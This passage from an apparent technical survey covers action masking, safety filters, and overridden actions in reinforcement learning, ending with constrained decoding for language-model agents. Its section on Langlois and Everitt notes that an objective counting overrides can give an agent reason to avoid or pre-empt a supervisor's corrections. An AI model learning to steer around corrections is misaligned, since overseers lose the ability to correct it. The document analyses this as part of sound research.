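If the mask wrongly allows the full server, the agent's estimate for it falls to 0.36 after three refusals, below the estimates for the other two servers. The agent then stops trying it, apart from occasional exploration. If the mask wrongly blocks the fast server, the agent gets no results from it, so the estimate stays at 0.5 and every job goes to the slow server. The agent loses 600 points this way over 1,000 jobs, compared with at most 3 points from the three refusals.

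A wrongly blocked action is also harder to notice. Refusals show up in a log, but an agent that never tries the fast server produces none, and its learning curve levels off as usual. A designer can look for such errors by occasionally lifting the mask in a simulator.

Training corrects a wrongly allowed action only if trying it lowers the reward. If the mask wrongly lets the patient job go to server C, the job runs and earns its reward, so the agent becomes more likely to break the rule. A designer who is unsure about an action can therefore leave it available when a failed attempt does little harm, but should block it when the attempt might succeed and break a hard constraint.

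### How much a wrongly blocked action matters

The loss depends on how often the agent needs the action and what it can do instead. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, measured this by removing feasible actions from agents in several games. In one, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to reach a goal while an opponent tries to intercept it. It can move in four directions or stay put. The table shows its average reward over five seeds:

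| Actions removed | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| "Up", everywhere | 0.71 |
| Each action with a probability of 30% | 0.04 |
| At most one per state, chosen by a program trained to do the most harm | −0.58 |

If "up" is missing, the agent takes another route, but it does badly when the missing action is the most important one in its current position.

Kujur approximates the loss as the probability of reaching a state multiplied by the difference in value between the best action there and the one the agent must take instead. Blocking an action worth 0.2 more than its replacement, in a state reached in half of all runs, loses 0.1 per run. So does blocking one worth 10 more in a state reached once in 100 runs. The approximation assumes the agent's other behaviour stays the same, but an agent that trains under the mask may learn to avoid the state, which reduces the loss.

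The share of correct entries in a mask is therefore a poor measure of its quality. In a simplified poker game, the agent lost 2.32 per hand with the harmful mask and 1.03 with a random mask that affected the same number of states. For the same reason, Zabounidis and colleagues weighted their feasibility classifier's errors by how much each would change the policy.

The poker agent lost more after further training under the mask. It lost 0.58 per hand when the mask was applied only after training, and 2.65 after it trained further with the mask in place. An agent trained under the mask from the start lost 2.71. The opponent was also learning and could exploit the restricted choices, so a dispatcher with no opponent would probably not get worse with training, but it still could not learn to use the blocked action.

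### Rules of thumb as masks

Designers sometimes block feasible actions on purpose. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used masks to make PPO agents follow rules that human planners might use. Some of these rules force a provably optimal move, while others only keep the agent close to a choice that is usually good.

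In their paint shop problem, cars of different colours arrive in random order. The agent can store them in a buffer with several lanes and retrieve them in a different order to reduce colour changes. The agent earns 1 for each car that needs no colour change and loses 10 for an infeasible action, such as retrieving a car from an empty lane. The masks block infeasible actions and enforce rules such as "if a car at the front of a lane matches the current colour, retrieve it".

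With a buffer of eight lanes and eight places per lane, the agent with all the masks needed about half as many colour changes as the agent with none. With a 2 × 2 buffer, the masks made almost no difference. In a test with a 4 × 4 buffer, the agent without a mask took 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward, while an agent that had only the mask for infeasible actions earned one from the first episode. The penalty may explain part of the delay, because one infeasible action cancels the reward from ten good retrievals. The study did not test a smaller penalty.

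Combining masks can leave the agent with no allowed action, for example when one mask forces it to retrieve a car and another forces it to store one. Stappert and colleagues therefore ranked the rules and applied a lower-ranked one only in states where the higher-ranked one blocked nothing.

In their second problem, a company must keep its electricity load below 1.24 all day. It can switch off its air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but at most three times a day. The agent sees a forecast for the next period and receives its only reward at the end of the day, 1 for success and −1 for failure. The mask allows a switch-off only if the forecast is above a chosen level. The table shows the share of days on which trained agents succeeded:

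| Standard deviation of forecast error | No mask, or a level of up to 0.60 | Level 0.80 | Level 1.00 | Level 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

An agent that picks "off" half the time uses up its three switch-offs in six periods on average, an hour and a half into the day. It then has none left for the peak, so it almost never has a success to learn from. A strict mask saves the switch-offs for periods when they might be needed.

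Even the best of these masks sometimes blocks the right action. With a forecast error of 0.20 and a true load of 1.30, the forecast falls below 1.20 about 31% of the time, and the mask then blocks a necessary switch-off. Looser masks make this mistake less often but let the agent waste more switch-offs, which evidently did more harm here.

### When a sensible rule raises costs

The inventory problem shows how a strict rule can backfire. The agent orders stock for a warehouse and pays 1 per period for each unit it holds, plus a charge for each sale it loses. A common rule of thumb is to order enough to bring the stock, including orders on their way, up to a target level. One mask kept the agent's order within 10 units of this rule, and another allowed any order at least as large as the rule's. The table shows the average cost per period:

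| Charge per lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1 | random | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 4 | random | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

When a lost sale costs 4, both masks lower the total cost by up to 5%. When it costs only 1, occasionally running out of stock is cheaper than always holding plenty, but the "at least the rule" mask blocks the smaller orders that would achieve this saving. That mask raises costs by 16% when delivery times are random. The study trained one agent per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

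The mask on waiting in the bearing study raised costs in a similar way. In both cases, a designer who saw only the masked agent's results could not tell that a cheaper policy existed. Rewarding the agent for following the rule would have left the other actions available, but the designer would have had to choose the size of the reward.

Stappert and colleagues also expect managers to trust an agent more if it follows rules they recognise, citing research on people's reluctance to rely on algorithms. But they did not measure trust or acceptance, only performance.

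They suggest that experts could also correct a trained agent by adding a mask instead of retraining it. This is quick, but it can cause the problem in Kalweit and colleagues' fork example, where the agent heads for a valuable option that the mask then blocks. Retraining under the new mask would let the agent choose a different route.

### When only an attempt reveals feasibility

Sometimes the designer cannot write even an approximate mask, or checking every action would take too long. Reboul and colleagues study an agent that must learn the mask by trying actions. In their masked decision process, an action is feasible if its score, the dot product of its known features and d unknown weights, is positive. Each attempt reveals the action's score, and an infeasible action ends the episode.

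The agent keeps track of every set of weights that fits the scores seen so far. This collection is called the *version space*, and each set of weights in it corresponds to a possible mask. Suppose there are two unknown weights, and their squares add up to at most 1. The agent tries an action with features (1, 0) and sees a score of 0.6. The first weight must then be 0.6, and the second must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. This is enough to classify some actions that the agent has never tried:

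| Features of the action | Possible scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.2 to 1.0 | feasible |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1.0 to −0.2 | infeasible |
| (1, 1) | −0.2 to 1.4 | unknown |

Trying the third action would reveal the second weight and show whether each of the other actions is feasible. If the model is right, this agent never wrongly blocks an action, because it blocks one only when every mask in the version space does.

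Reboul and colleagues first propose an optimistic algorithm. Before each episode, the agent looks for the plan that would earn the most under any mask in the version space. If all the actions in the plan are feasible, the agent earns at least as much as it would from the best plan under the true mask. If one is infeasible, the agent learns something new about the weights from its score, which can happen at most d times. Over T episodes of H steps, with each step worth up to 1 point, the total expected loss is therefore at most H × min(T, d).

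For comparison, the lower bound from the room with one working door, written for any number of episodes, is

(H/4) × min(T, d − 1).

The room has d − 1 doors, and the agent learns nothing from a wrong choice about which of the others is right. With 20 unknown weights and 100 steps, an agent that never repeats a door tries nine wrong doors on average and loses 900 points. The formula gives 475 because the proof replaces the exact average with a simpler expression that holds for any number of episodes. The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way with H, T and d, so no algorithm can improve on the optimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

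### Choosing where to experiment

On other problems, the optimistic algorithm can lose far more than necessary. In the variation with a detour, for example, it never uses the tests at the end of the detour, which incur smaller losses.

To avoid this, Reboul and colleagues calculate a price for each way of reaching an untested action:

price = (highest total reward still possible − reward collected before the test) / probability of reaching the test.

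A failed test in the first room loses 100 − 0 = 100 points, while one at the end of the detour loses 100 − 98 = 2. The planning algorithm picks the route that minimises this loss and uses only actions it knows to be feasible on the way. Ten tests at the end of the detour so lose at most 20 points, compared with 1,000 for ten failures in the first room. The agent still has to find a door to the detour first, and it may lose a few full episodes doing so.

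In 1,000 small random problems, the two algorithms performed about equally well when they started with no information about the mask. Planning had a clearer advantage when the agent already knew the mask from a similar task, because the agent could safely use more actions on the way to a test.

The same idea can help after a feasible-set shift. If the designer knows the most the weights could have moved, the agent can widen its version space by that distance instead of starting again. Over five tasks with gradually changing masks, the planning algorithm's lead grew with each task. Earlier knowledge was less useful when the changes between tasks were larger.

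These results require exact scores, but most real systems provide less information. A server might report that a job needs two more cores, which is close to a score, or only that the job was rejected. In the two-weight example, an agent told only that the action (1, 0) is feasible could infer that the first weight is positive. It could not classify (1, 0.5), because weights of 0.1 and −0.9 would make that action infeasible.

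### Remembering violations instead of averaging them

An agent that remembers which actions failed, like those of Reboul and colleagues, never repeats a known violation. If a penalised agent's policy gives an infeasible action a 1% probability in a state it visits 10,000 times, the agent will try that action about 100 times.

*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to learn feasibility separately from reward. Its agents were trained to play Zork, a text adventure in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox". If a command makes no sense, the game displays a message such as "There are no trees to climb". One network learned the value of each command, and another learned to predict which commands would produce such a message.

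To avoid wrongly blocking useful commands, the agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the predicted chance of a complaint and removes a command only if the result is above a threshold, set at 0.6 in the experiments. If the prediction is 0.9 and the margin is 0.4, the result is 0.5 and the command stays available. Once more experience has reduced the margin to 0.2, the result is 0.7 and the agent removes the command. Under the theory's assumptions, this procedure keeps every useful command with high probability and tries each useless one only a limited number of times. The Zork agents used a fixed constant for the margin and features from a neural network, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

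Learning to remove commands helped in a quest with 215 commands, where the agent did about as well as one given a hand-made list of 35 and much better than an ordinary DQN. It did not make up for starting with a much longer list in the full game, where the agent scored 16 out of 350 points with 1,227 commands and 39 with a list of 131 taken from a walkthrough.

### Learning to read the board

An agent can learn a mask from fewer failures if the designer already knows the rules. In Han and colleagues' Sudoku and queens experiments, the agent sees the board as an image or a list of numbers, and only has to learn to read it from feedback on which moves broke a rule.

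A neural network estimates how likely each possible description of the board is, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible descriptions, such as a cell with two numbers. The program uses the most likely description to check every action and masks those that would break a rule.

This design lets the agent discover some wrongly blocked actions. Suppose the network misreads a 1 as a 4. The mask then blocks other 4s in that row and allows another 1. If the agent places the 1 and breaks the rule, the feedback can correct the misreading and unblock the 4s. If the network predicted the feasibility of each action separately, feedback on the 1 would not help correct the prediction for the 4.

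The table compares the method with ordinary PPO and with PLPG, which learns a soft mask that makes suspect actions less likely. It shows the final reward, followed by the share of training episodes with at least one violation:

| Problem | PPO | PLPG | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 queens | −0.1 (100%) | 1.0 (42%) | 1.0 (1%) |
| 10 queens | −0.6 (100%) | −1.6 (98%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| Colouring a network so that neighbours differ | −2.3 (100%) | −2.1 (11%) | 1.0 (0.2%) |
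| 5 × 5 Sudoku with handwritten digits | −2.2 (100%) | −1.4 (54%) | 0.8 (3%) |

Most of the learned mask's violations came early in training, before the network could reliably recognise the board state. Replacing the logical circuit with an ordinary neural network made performance highly unstable.

The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of facts and rules, although the program has to build it only once. The method also depends on correct rules. If the designer writes a condition that is too strict, the mask will block feasible actions even with a perfect reading of the board. Han and colleagues leave unknown and incorrect rules to future work.

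### Too many actions to check

In some problems, checking one action is quick but checking all of them takes too long. *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Karunasena and colleagues, 2023) studies the placement of emergency vehicles across a city. Each action assigns every vehicle to a district. A vehicle can move only to a neighbouring district, and the vehicles have to stay close enough to work together.

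The agent uses a generative network, which proposes complete assignments without scoring every possible one. The program checks a batch of proposals, discards the infeasible ones and picks one of the rest at random, so the agent never carries out an infeasible action. In the largest version, it checked 64 proposals per step, whereas a full mask required 1,000 checks. The agent needed more training steps than one with a full mask but learned about ten times faster in real time.

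Discarding infeasible proposals changes the policy in the same way as a mask. If 20% of the network's probability is on feasible actions, a feasible action with a probability of 5% becomes 25% likely after the check. The learning update has to account for this, so the program estimates the total feasible probability from the share of proposals that pass. When Chen and colleagues left out this correction, the number of feasible proposals fell rapidly, and training could crash because none were left.

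The method works poorly when feasible actions are rare. If 10% of the proposals are feasible, a batch of 64 almost always contains at least one. The chance of finding one in a batch falls to 47% when 1% are feasible, and to 6% when 0.1% are. The program then has to draw many batches for a single decision and loses the time it saved by not computing the full mask.

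## Continuous actions and overridden choices

A mask removes entries from a list of actions, but there is no such list when the action can be any number in a range, such as the force a robot arm applies or the dose a pump delivers. Designers usually let the agent propose a number and have a separate program, often called a filter, change it if it is unsafe. What the agent learns depends on whether training attributes the reward to the proposed action or to the one carried out.

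### Why a force cannot be struck from a list

Suppose an arm's motor can apply any force from −10 to 10 newtons, where the sign gives the direction. When a person stands nearby, only forces from −2 to 4 newtons are safe. The policy network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the agent draws its force from that distribution. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, 84% of the draws are unsafe, but a program can't rule them out by overwriting their logits, because the network doesn't output a logit for each force.

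The designer could divide the range into steps and mask the infeasible ones. But with ten steps per motor, six motors have a million possible actions, and using fewer steps may leave out the best force. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) mentions a driving study in which a masked agent with only three actions reached its goal less often than a filtered agent with continuous actions, possibly because the steps were so coarse.

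They sort the alternatives into three groups. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it, such as a random safe force or the output of a fallback controller. *Projection* swaps it for the nearest safe action. *Continuous masking* converts the agent's whole range into the safe range, so every proposal corresponds to a safe force. The table shows what the arm does under each, using a version of masking explained below:

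| Method | Agent proposes 6 (unsafe) | Agent proposes 3 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a fallback of 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Replacement at random | anything from −2 to 4 | 3 |
| Projection | 4 | 3 |
| Continuous mask | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Replacement and projection do not change safe proposed actions, while the mask changes nearly all of them. For example, the masked agent has to propose 10 newtons to apply 4.

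The methods also need different amounts of information. Replacement needs only a test of the proposed action and one action known to be safe. Projection must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and masking needs a description of the whole safe set. For the guarantee to hold, the safety test must also account for later steps, as with the dead ends of discrete masks. Krasowski and colleagues compute a set of states from which some action always keeps the system inside the set, despite any disturbance within known bounds. An action is safe if it cannot lead out of that set.

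### Three masks for a continuous range

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three continuous masks. The *ray mask* draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the distance along it:

safe action = c + (distance from c to the edge of the safe set / distance from c to the edge of the full range) × (proposal − c).

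For the arm, the centre c is 1 newton. In the positive direction, the safe set ends 3 newtons from the centre and the full range ends 9 newtons from it, so a proposal of 6 newtons becomes 1 + (3/9) × 5 = 2.67 newtons. Two different proposals never become the same force. The policy-gradient formula keeps its usual form because the shrinking does not depend on the network's parameters.

The *generator mask* builds the safe set from a centre and several arrows. The network chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each arrow, and the program scales the arrows by these numbers and adds them to the centre. This helps when the safe range for one motor depends on the value chosen for another. Suppose a drone has two rotors, each with a thrust from 0 to 10, and the thrusts may differ by at most 2. On a graph, the safe combinations form a diagonal strip with an area of 36. A mask that gives each rotor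 its own fixed range can cover an area of at most 4, for example by keeping both thrusts between 4 and 6. With a centre of (5, 5) and the arrows (4, 4) for climbing and (1, −1) for tilting, the generator mask covers an area of 32.

The *distributional mask* is the most similar to the discrete one. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest, so the arm would draw only from the 16% of its distribution that lies between −2 and 4. With several action dimensions, the program cannot sample from the rescaled distribution directly, so it takes a random walk inside the safe set. Stolz and colleagues used N³ steps for N action dimensions, or 216 steps per action for a robot with six joints. The exact update also needs a correction for the total safe probability, which they left out because it was too hard to compute. This omission creates the same mismatch between sampling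 and update as Huang and Ontañón's naive masking, and Stolz and colleagues suggest it as one reason why agents with this mask sometimes learned more slowly.

They trained PPO on four tasks with ten seeds each. In one, a "seeker" moves around an obstacle to a goal. Two others involve stabilising a simulated drone, and in the last a two-legged robot walks under a limit on total motor power. The table gives the average return of the trained agents:

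| Task | Safe share of the range | PPO alone | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| Drone in two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not run |

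All the masks beat plain PPO, but on the drones they did no better than random replacement. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues conclude that masks outperform replacement when the safe share is not too small. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern. It had the smallest safe share, but the ray mask still scored eight times as much as replacement there.

Plain PPO failed on the walking task because exceeding the power limit ended the episode, and more than 92% of the possible actions exceed it. When the researchers removed the limit, PPO scored slightly higher than the agent with the ray mask, but it almost always used more power than the limit had allowed.

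The generator mask needed 36 arrows to approximate the power limit, so the network had to output 36 numbers to control six joints. In early tests with 12 arrows, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. On this task, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with plain PPO, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. It would have taken about 170 times as long with the distributional mask, so the researchers left that one out.

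All three masks require a convex safe set, meaning that every action between two safe actions is also safe. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right but cannot go straight ahead, its safe actions form two separate sets, and these masks cannot cover both.

### The policy an agent holds and the one it carries out

With replacement or projection, the agent proposes one action and the environment receives another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model this by adding a rule to the usual decision process. The rule sets the probability that each action is carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. They call the agent's own policy the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. The model also covers actions changed by a human supervisor, a discrete mask or a damaged motor.

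Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a street or a shortcut. The street leads to the customer and is worth 6. The shortcut leads in one step to a gate, where the action "enter" completes the delivery for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot learns to take it. Then a guard arrives and sends the robot back to the junction every time it chooses "enter".

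Suppose the robot uses Q-learning and records the action it carried out. After each refusal, it updates its estimate for "go back" and leaves its estimate for "enter" at 10. Q-learning values the gate by the highest estimate there, so the shortcut still appears to be worth 9. Apart from occasional random moves, the robot keeps walking between the junction and the gate and never delivers anything.

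Langlois and Everitt prove the general result behind this example. Q-learning searches for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which an action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. That equation does not include the override rule, so its solution gives the best policy for a world without overrides, even if the agent was trained with them. Applying a mask inside the maximum, as in the case for masking, changes the equation and lets the agent adapt to the overrides.

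An agent that directly maximises total reward would adapt to the guard. Evolution strategies, for example, try out complete policies and keep those that earn the most. They would favour the street, which earns 6, over the shortcut, which earns 0, regardless of why the rewards differ.

Sarsa uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum, so what it learns depends on which action counts as the next one. If it uses the action that the virtual policy would choose, it ignores the guard, as Q-learning does. If it uses the action that the robot carries out, it bases the value of the shortcut on "go back" and learns to take the street. This robot would still try to enter if something put it at the gate, because its action values account for later overrides but not for an override of the current action. In some environments, this version has no stable solution.

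The convergence proofs assume a table with one value per state and action, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and endless repetition of every action in every state. A repetition counts only if the system carries out the action. A guard who never lets the robot through breaks this condition, so the estimate of 10 in the example is left over from before the guard arrived. If the guard had been there from the start and all estimates had begun at zero, the robot would have had no reason to try the gate. The proofs still cover a guard who lets the robot through once in 100 attempts. Q-learning would then value the shortcut at 9, although the robot would earn only about 0.45 by choosing it.

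The result also depends on which action the program records. If it stores "enter" whenever the robot selects that action, even if overridden, the override becomes part of how the environment responds. The estimate for "enter" falls to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the shortcut falls to 4.86, and the robot takes the street. This works only if the override depends on the state and the proposed action alone, which is not the case when a supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding.

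An objective that accounts for overrides can give the agent a reason to prefer states where they are rarer, or to adjust its choices so as not to trigger them. Leaving overrides out of the objective removes both reasons, but the agent then also fails to avoid things that damage its ability to act. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can choose the learning method according to whether it matters more to remove the agent's reasons for avoiding overrides or to have it protect its ability to act.

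### Which action gets the credit

Krasowski and colleagues tested what happens to learning when the program records different things after a correction. They compared four learning signals:

| Learning signal | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | the proposal | reward of the action carried out |
| Penalty | the proposal | the same reward minus a penalty |
| Credit to the safe action | the action carried out | reward of that action |
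| Both | one entry for each | with the penalty on the proposal only |

The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to stabilise a drone in two dimensions. The experiments used five learning algorithms, three with continuous actions and two with discrete ones, and ten seeds for each. Training lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the drone. The agents without a filter still broke the safety limits at the end of training, while none of the filtered or masked agents ever did.

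On the drone, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward, averaged over all five algorithms with no penalty. It also needed far fewer corrections than projection. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection often puts the system in a difficult position. It moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, and from there the next step may offer few safe actions. After several unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any remain. Small rounding errors can then leave the optimisation problem without a solution, so projection needs a fallback as well.

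Masking performed worse than replacement in this benchmark, but the continuous mask was crude. It allowed only a separate range for each action dimension, centred on the middle of the full range. It worked well on the pendulum and gave mixed results on the drone. Stolz and colleagues' later masks matched replacement on a similar drone, so the benchmark's ranking probably reflects this particular mask more than masking in general.

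Among the learning signals, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. On average, agents trained with the penalty even earned more reward than agents with no filter. A constant penalty that did not depend on the size of the correction was enough.

Crediting the safe action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. The arm example suggests why. A basic policy-gradient update moves the mean of the normal distribution in proportion to (action − mean) / variance. With a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, this term is −0.5 for projection to 4 newtons and −1.75 for random replacement by −1 newtons, a force the policy would almost never have chosen. Krasowski and colleagues found that the problem was worst for PPO, which is designed for data from its current policy. They recommend crediting the safe action only with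 methods that can learn from other policies' behaviour.

Storing the safe action for training matches the case in which Langlois and Everitt's Q-learner ignores overrides. Such an agent learns how good the safe actions are, but the corrections don't directly discourage it from proposing unsafe ones. Langlois and Everitt's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the benchmark, which used neural networks and mostly other algorithms.

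### When many proposals become the same action

Projection loses information that the agent could use to improve its proposals. If the highest safe force is 4 newtons, proposals of 5, 6 and 9 all become 4 and lead to the same reward and next state, so the agent cannot learn from experience to prefer one over another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (journal version, March 2026) calls this *action aliasing* and examines how it affects two ways of building the filter into training.

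The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the agent learns the value of its proposed actions without any information about the projection. Alternatively, the designer can treat the projection as the last layer of the policy. The agent then learns the value of safe actions only, and training differentiates through the projection to calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the safe one.

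The difference matters most for methods such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of each action, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. Suppose the best force is 2 newtons and the policy currently proposes 6. With the projection in the environment, a perfect critic gives every proposal above 4 the same value, so its slope there is zero and the policy doesn't move. With the projection in the policy, the critic correctly values 3 above 4, but a small change to the proposal of 6 leaves the safe action at 4. Training multiplies the critic's slope by the rate at which the safe action changes with the proposal, which is zero, so the policy doesn't move in this case either.

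With two or more action dimensions, the agent loses the ability to learn only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. It can still learn to move its action along the edge, but at a corner it may be unable to learn in any direction.

In theory, both designs have the same best achievable return, and basic methods that sample actions from a distribution and learn only state values make identical updates under either design. In the experiments, A2C, one such method, produced exactly the same results under both.

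For TD3, putting the projection in the policy did more harm, and several training runs with this design never converged on the harder tasks. The zero gradient in this design is exact, whereas an imperfect learned critic may have some useful slope where a perfect one would be flat.

A penalty can restore the missing direction. The researchers subtracted the squared distance between the proposal and the safe action, multiplied by a weight w, from the reward. A proposal of 6 loses 4w and a proposal of 5 loses w, so the agent can tell that 5 is better. When the projection is in the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot help, because the program still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. The researchers tried two other remedies for this design. One adds the squared distance to the policy's loss, which moves proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further. The other trains an extra critic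 to predict all future penalties and passes this information to the policy without going through the projection. That can also move proposals into the interior, because some actions at the edge lead to more corrections later.

They tested both designs on a pendulum, a drone, a seeker that has to pass close to obstacles, and a building's heat pump and battery. Each version had seven training runs. The table shows TD3's average return, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy:

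| Task | In the environment, no penalty | In the environment, penalty | In the policy, no remedy | In the policy, better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

With a remedy, the projection in the policy earned more reward than the penalty on three tasks and about the same on the drone. The comparison somewhat favours the projection, because its results are the best of eight versions and the penalty's are the best of four. Training with the projection in the policy took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. The researchers consider the projection in the environment a strong starting point, especially when the right penalty weight is hard to find.

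### What a penalty for being corrected adds

Without a filter, a penalty has to outweigh what the agent could gain by breaking the rule. A filter removes that gain by replacing the unsafe action before it is carried out. If projection turns a proposal of 6 into 4, the agent could have proposed 4 itself and avoided the penalty. The same applies to a fallback action, and a random replacement is on average no better than the best safe action. For a perfect learner, any penalty above zero would therefore eliminate corrections without lowering the best achievable return.

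Real learners don't behave this neatly. The table shows how the penalty weight affected TD3 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* when the projection was part of the environment. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the average number of corrections per test run:

| Task | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | −49.4 (194) | −49.8 (170) | −43.8 (64) | −42.8 (46) |
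| Building | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −20.0 (0.4) | −20.9 (0) |
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −29.3 (0) | −45.5 (0) |
| Seeker | −34.2 (84) | −34.2 (86) | −32.7 (80) | −48.1 (97) |

On the drone, the largest penalty removed three quarters of the corrections and raised the return. The drone's target position is in the middle of the safe region, so staying safe and doing the task well require much the same behaviour. In the building, the penalty removed nearly all the corrections, but the return fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs. The trained pendulum agent needed hardly any corrections even without the penalty, and adding it made the return much worse.

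Exploration may explain part of this loss. Training adds random noise to TD3's actions, so an agent that aims just inside the limit will sometimes overshoot and incur the penalty. It can avoid this by staying further from the limit, as Sarsa does on the cliff, even if the best actions are close to it. On the seeker task, the best actions are usually close to the limit, and the largest penalty lowered the return and even increased the number of corrections.

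A2C depended more on the penalty. On the pendulum, the filter corrected it 170 times per run without a penalty, and it scored −177. A weight of 0.5 cut the corrections to 0.5 per run and raised the score to −25, but with a weight of 2 the score fell back to −156. On the seeker, even a weight of 0.1 made its results slightly worse, and a weight of 1 raised the corrections from 57 to 100 per run.

Fewer corrections do not always mean a higher return, either. The best TD3 agent on the pendulum had its projection in the policy and still needed about 17 corrections per run. As long as the filter stays on, corrections don't make the system less safe. They matter more if each one wears out the equipment or interrupts a human supervisor, or if the designer hopes to remove the filter later. In the building, a weight of 0.1 was enough to remove about four fifths of the corrections.

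## Illegal moves and invalid tool calls in language-model agents

A language-model agent writes its action as text, such as a chess move or a line of code. It produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and another program then tries to read an action from it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that by default the model can pick any token in its vocabulary at every step, so it has to learn from the reward which strings are valid.

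*GameWorld* (2026), a video-game benchmark, separates two kinds of failure. Either the model's output contains no readable action, often because the model ran out of space while reasoning, or it contains an action that the rules don't allow. An agent that picks from a fixed list of actions can fail only in the second way.

Failure rates vary widely between models. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test of Chinese chess, GPT-5.5 lost no games through an invalid or missing move when it could see the board, while Qwen 3.7 Max lost 25.5% of its games that way. Mistral Large 3's rate of such losses rose from 1.1% to 93.8% when it had restricted information about the board.

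### Masking one token at a time

*Constrained decoding* is the equivalent of a mask for text. Before each token, a program zeroes the probability of every token that cannot lead to a valid action and rescales the rest. The result is always valid under the rules the program checks. For example, a grammar for tool calls can ensure that a tool's name exists, but not that server A has enough free cores.

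Masking tokens can change an agent's priorities in a way that masking complete actions does not. Suppose the dispatcher starts with "send" 90% of the time and "wait" 10%. After "send", it writes "to A" 99% of the time and "to B" 1%, but only B has room. The token mask allows "send", because a feasible action can follow, and then leaves B as the only option:

| Action | No mask | Mask on each token | Mask on complete actions |
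|---|---|---|---|
| Send to A | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Send to B | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Wait | 10% | 10% | 92% |

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "trap" for a valid token that leads to a poor continuation. Avoiding traps exactly would require summing the probabilities of every valid way to finish the text. This is easy for three short actions but usually impractical for longer outputs. Several token sequences can also express the same action, so *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines an action's probability as the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences.

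Valid actions can still be bad ones. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, on a newly written strategy game without training them on it. When the models wrote moves freely, 98% of their decisions were invalid and they won no games against the reference players. Choosing from a numbered list of legal moves eliminated invalid decisions, but the models still won just 10% and 2% of 50 games against an opponent that moved at random. They took an average of 0.9 and 0.4 actions before ending a turn, compared with 2.8 for the random player. Ending the turn is always legal, so the mask did not stop the models from ending turns early.

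Tuccio and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by training models with constrained decoding. The tasks were translation into sign-language notation, text classification and finding names in text. Under the same grammar, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the original models, on scales of 0 to 100.

The researchers sampled outputs with the grammar but computed the update from the unmasked probabilities, as in Huang and Ontañón's naive masking. They chose this because rescaled probabilities hide how unlikely a valid output was under the original model. But as with naive masking, the effects on invalid tokens can cancel out, so this doesn't necessarily teach the model the grammar. They left the grammar on when they tested the trained models.

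### Chess moves listed in the prompt

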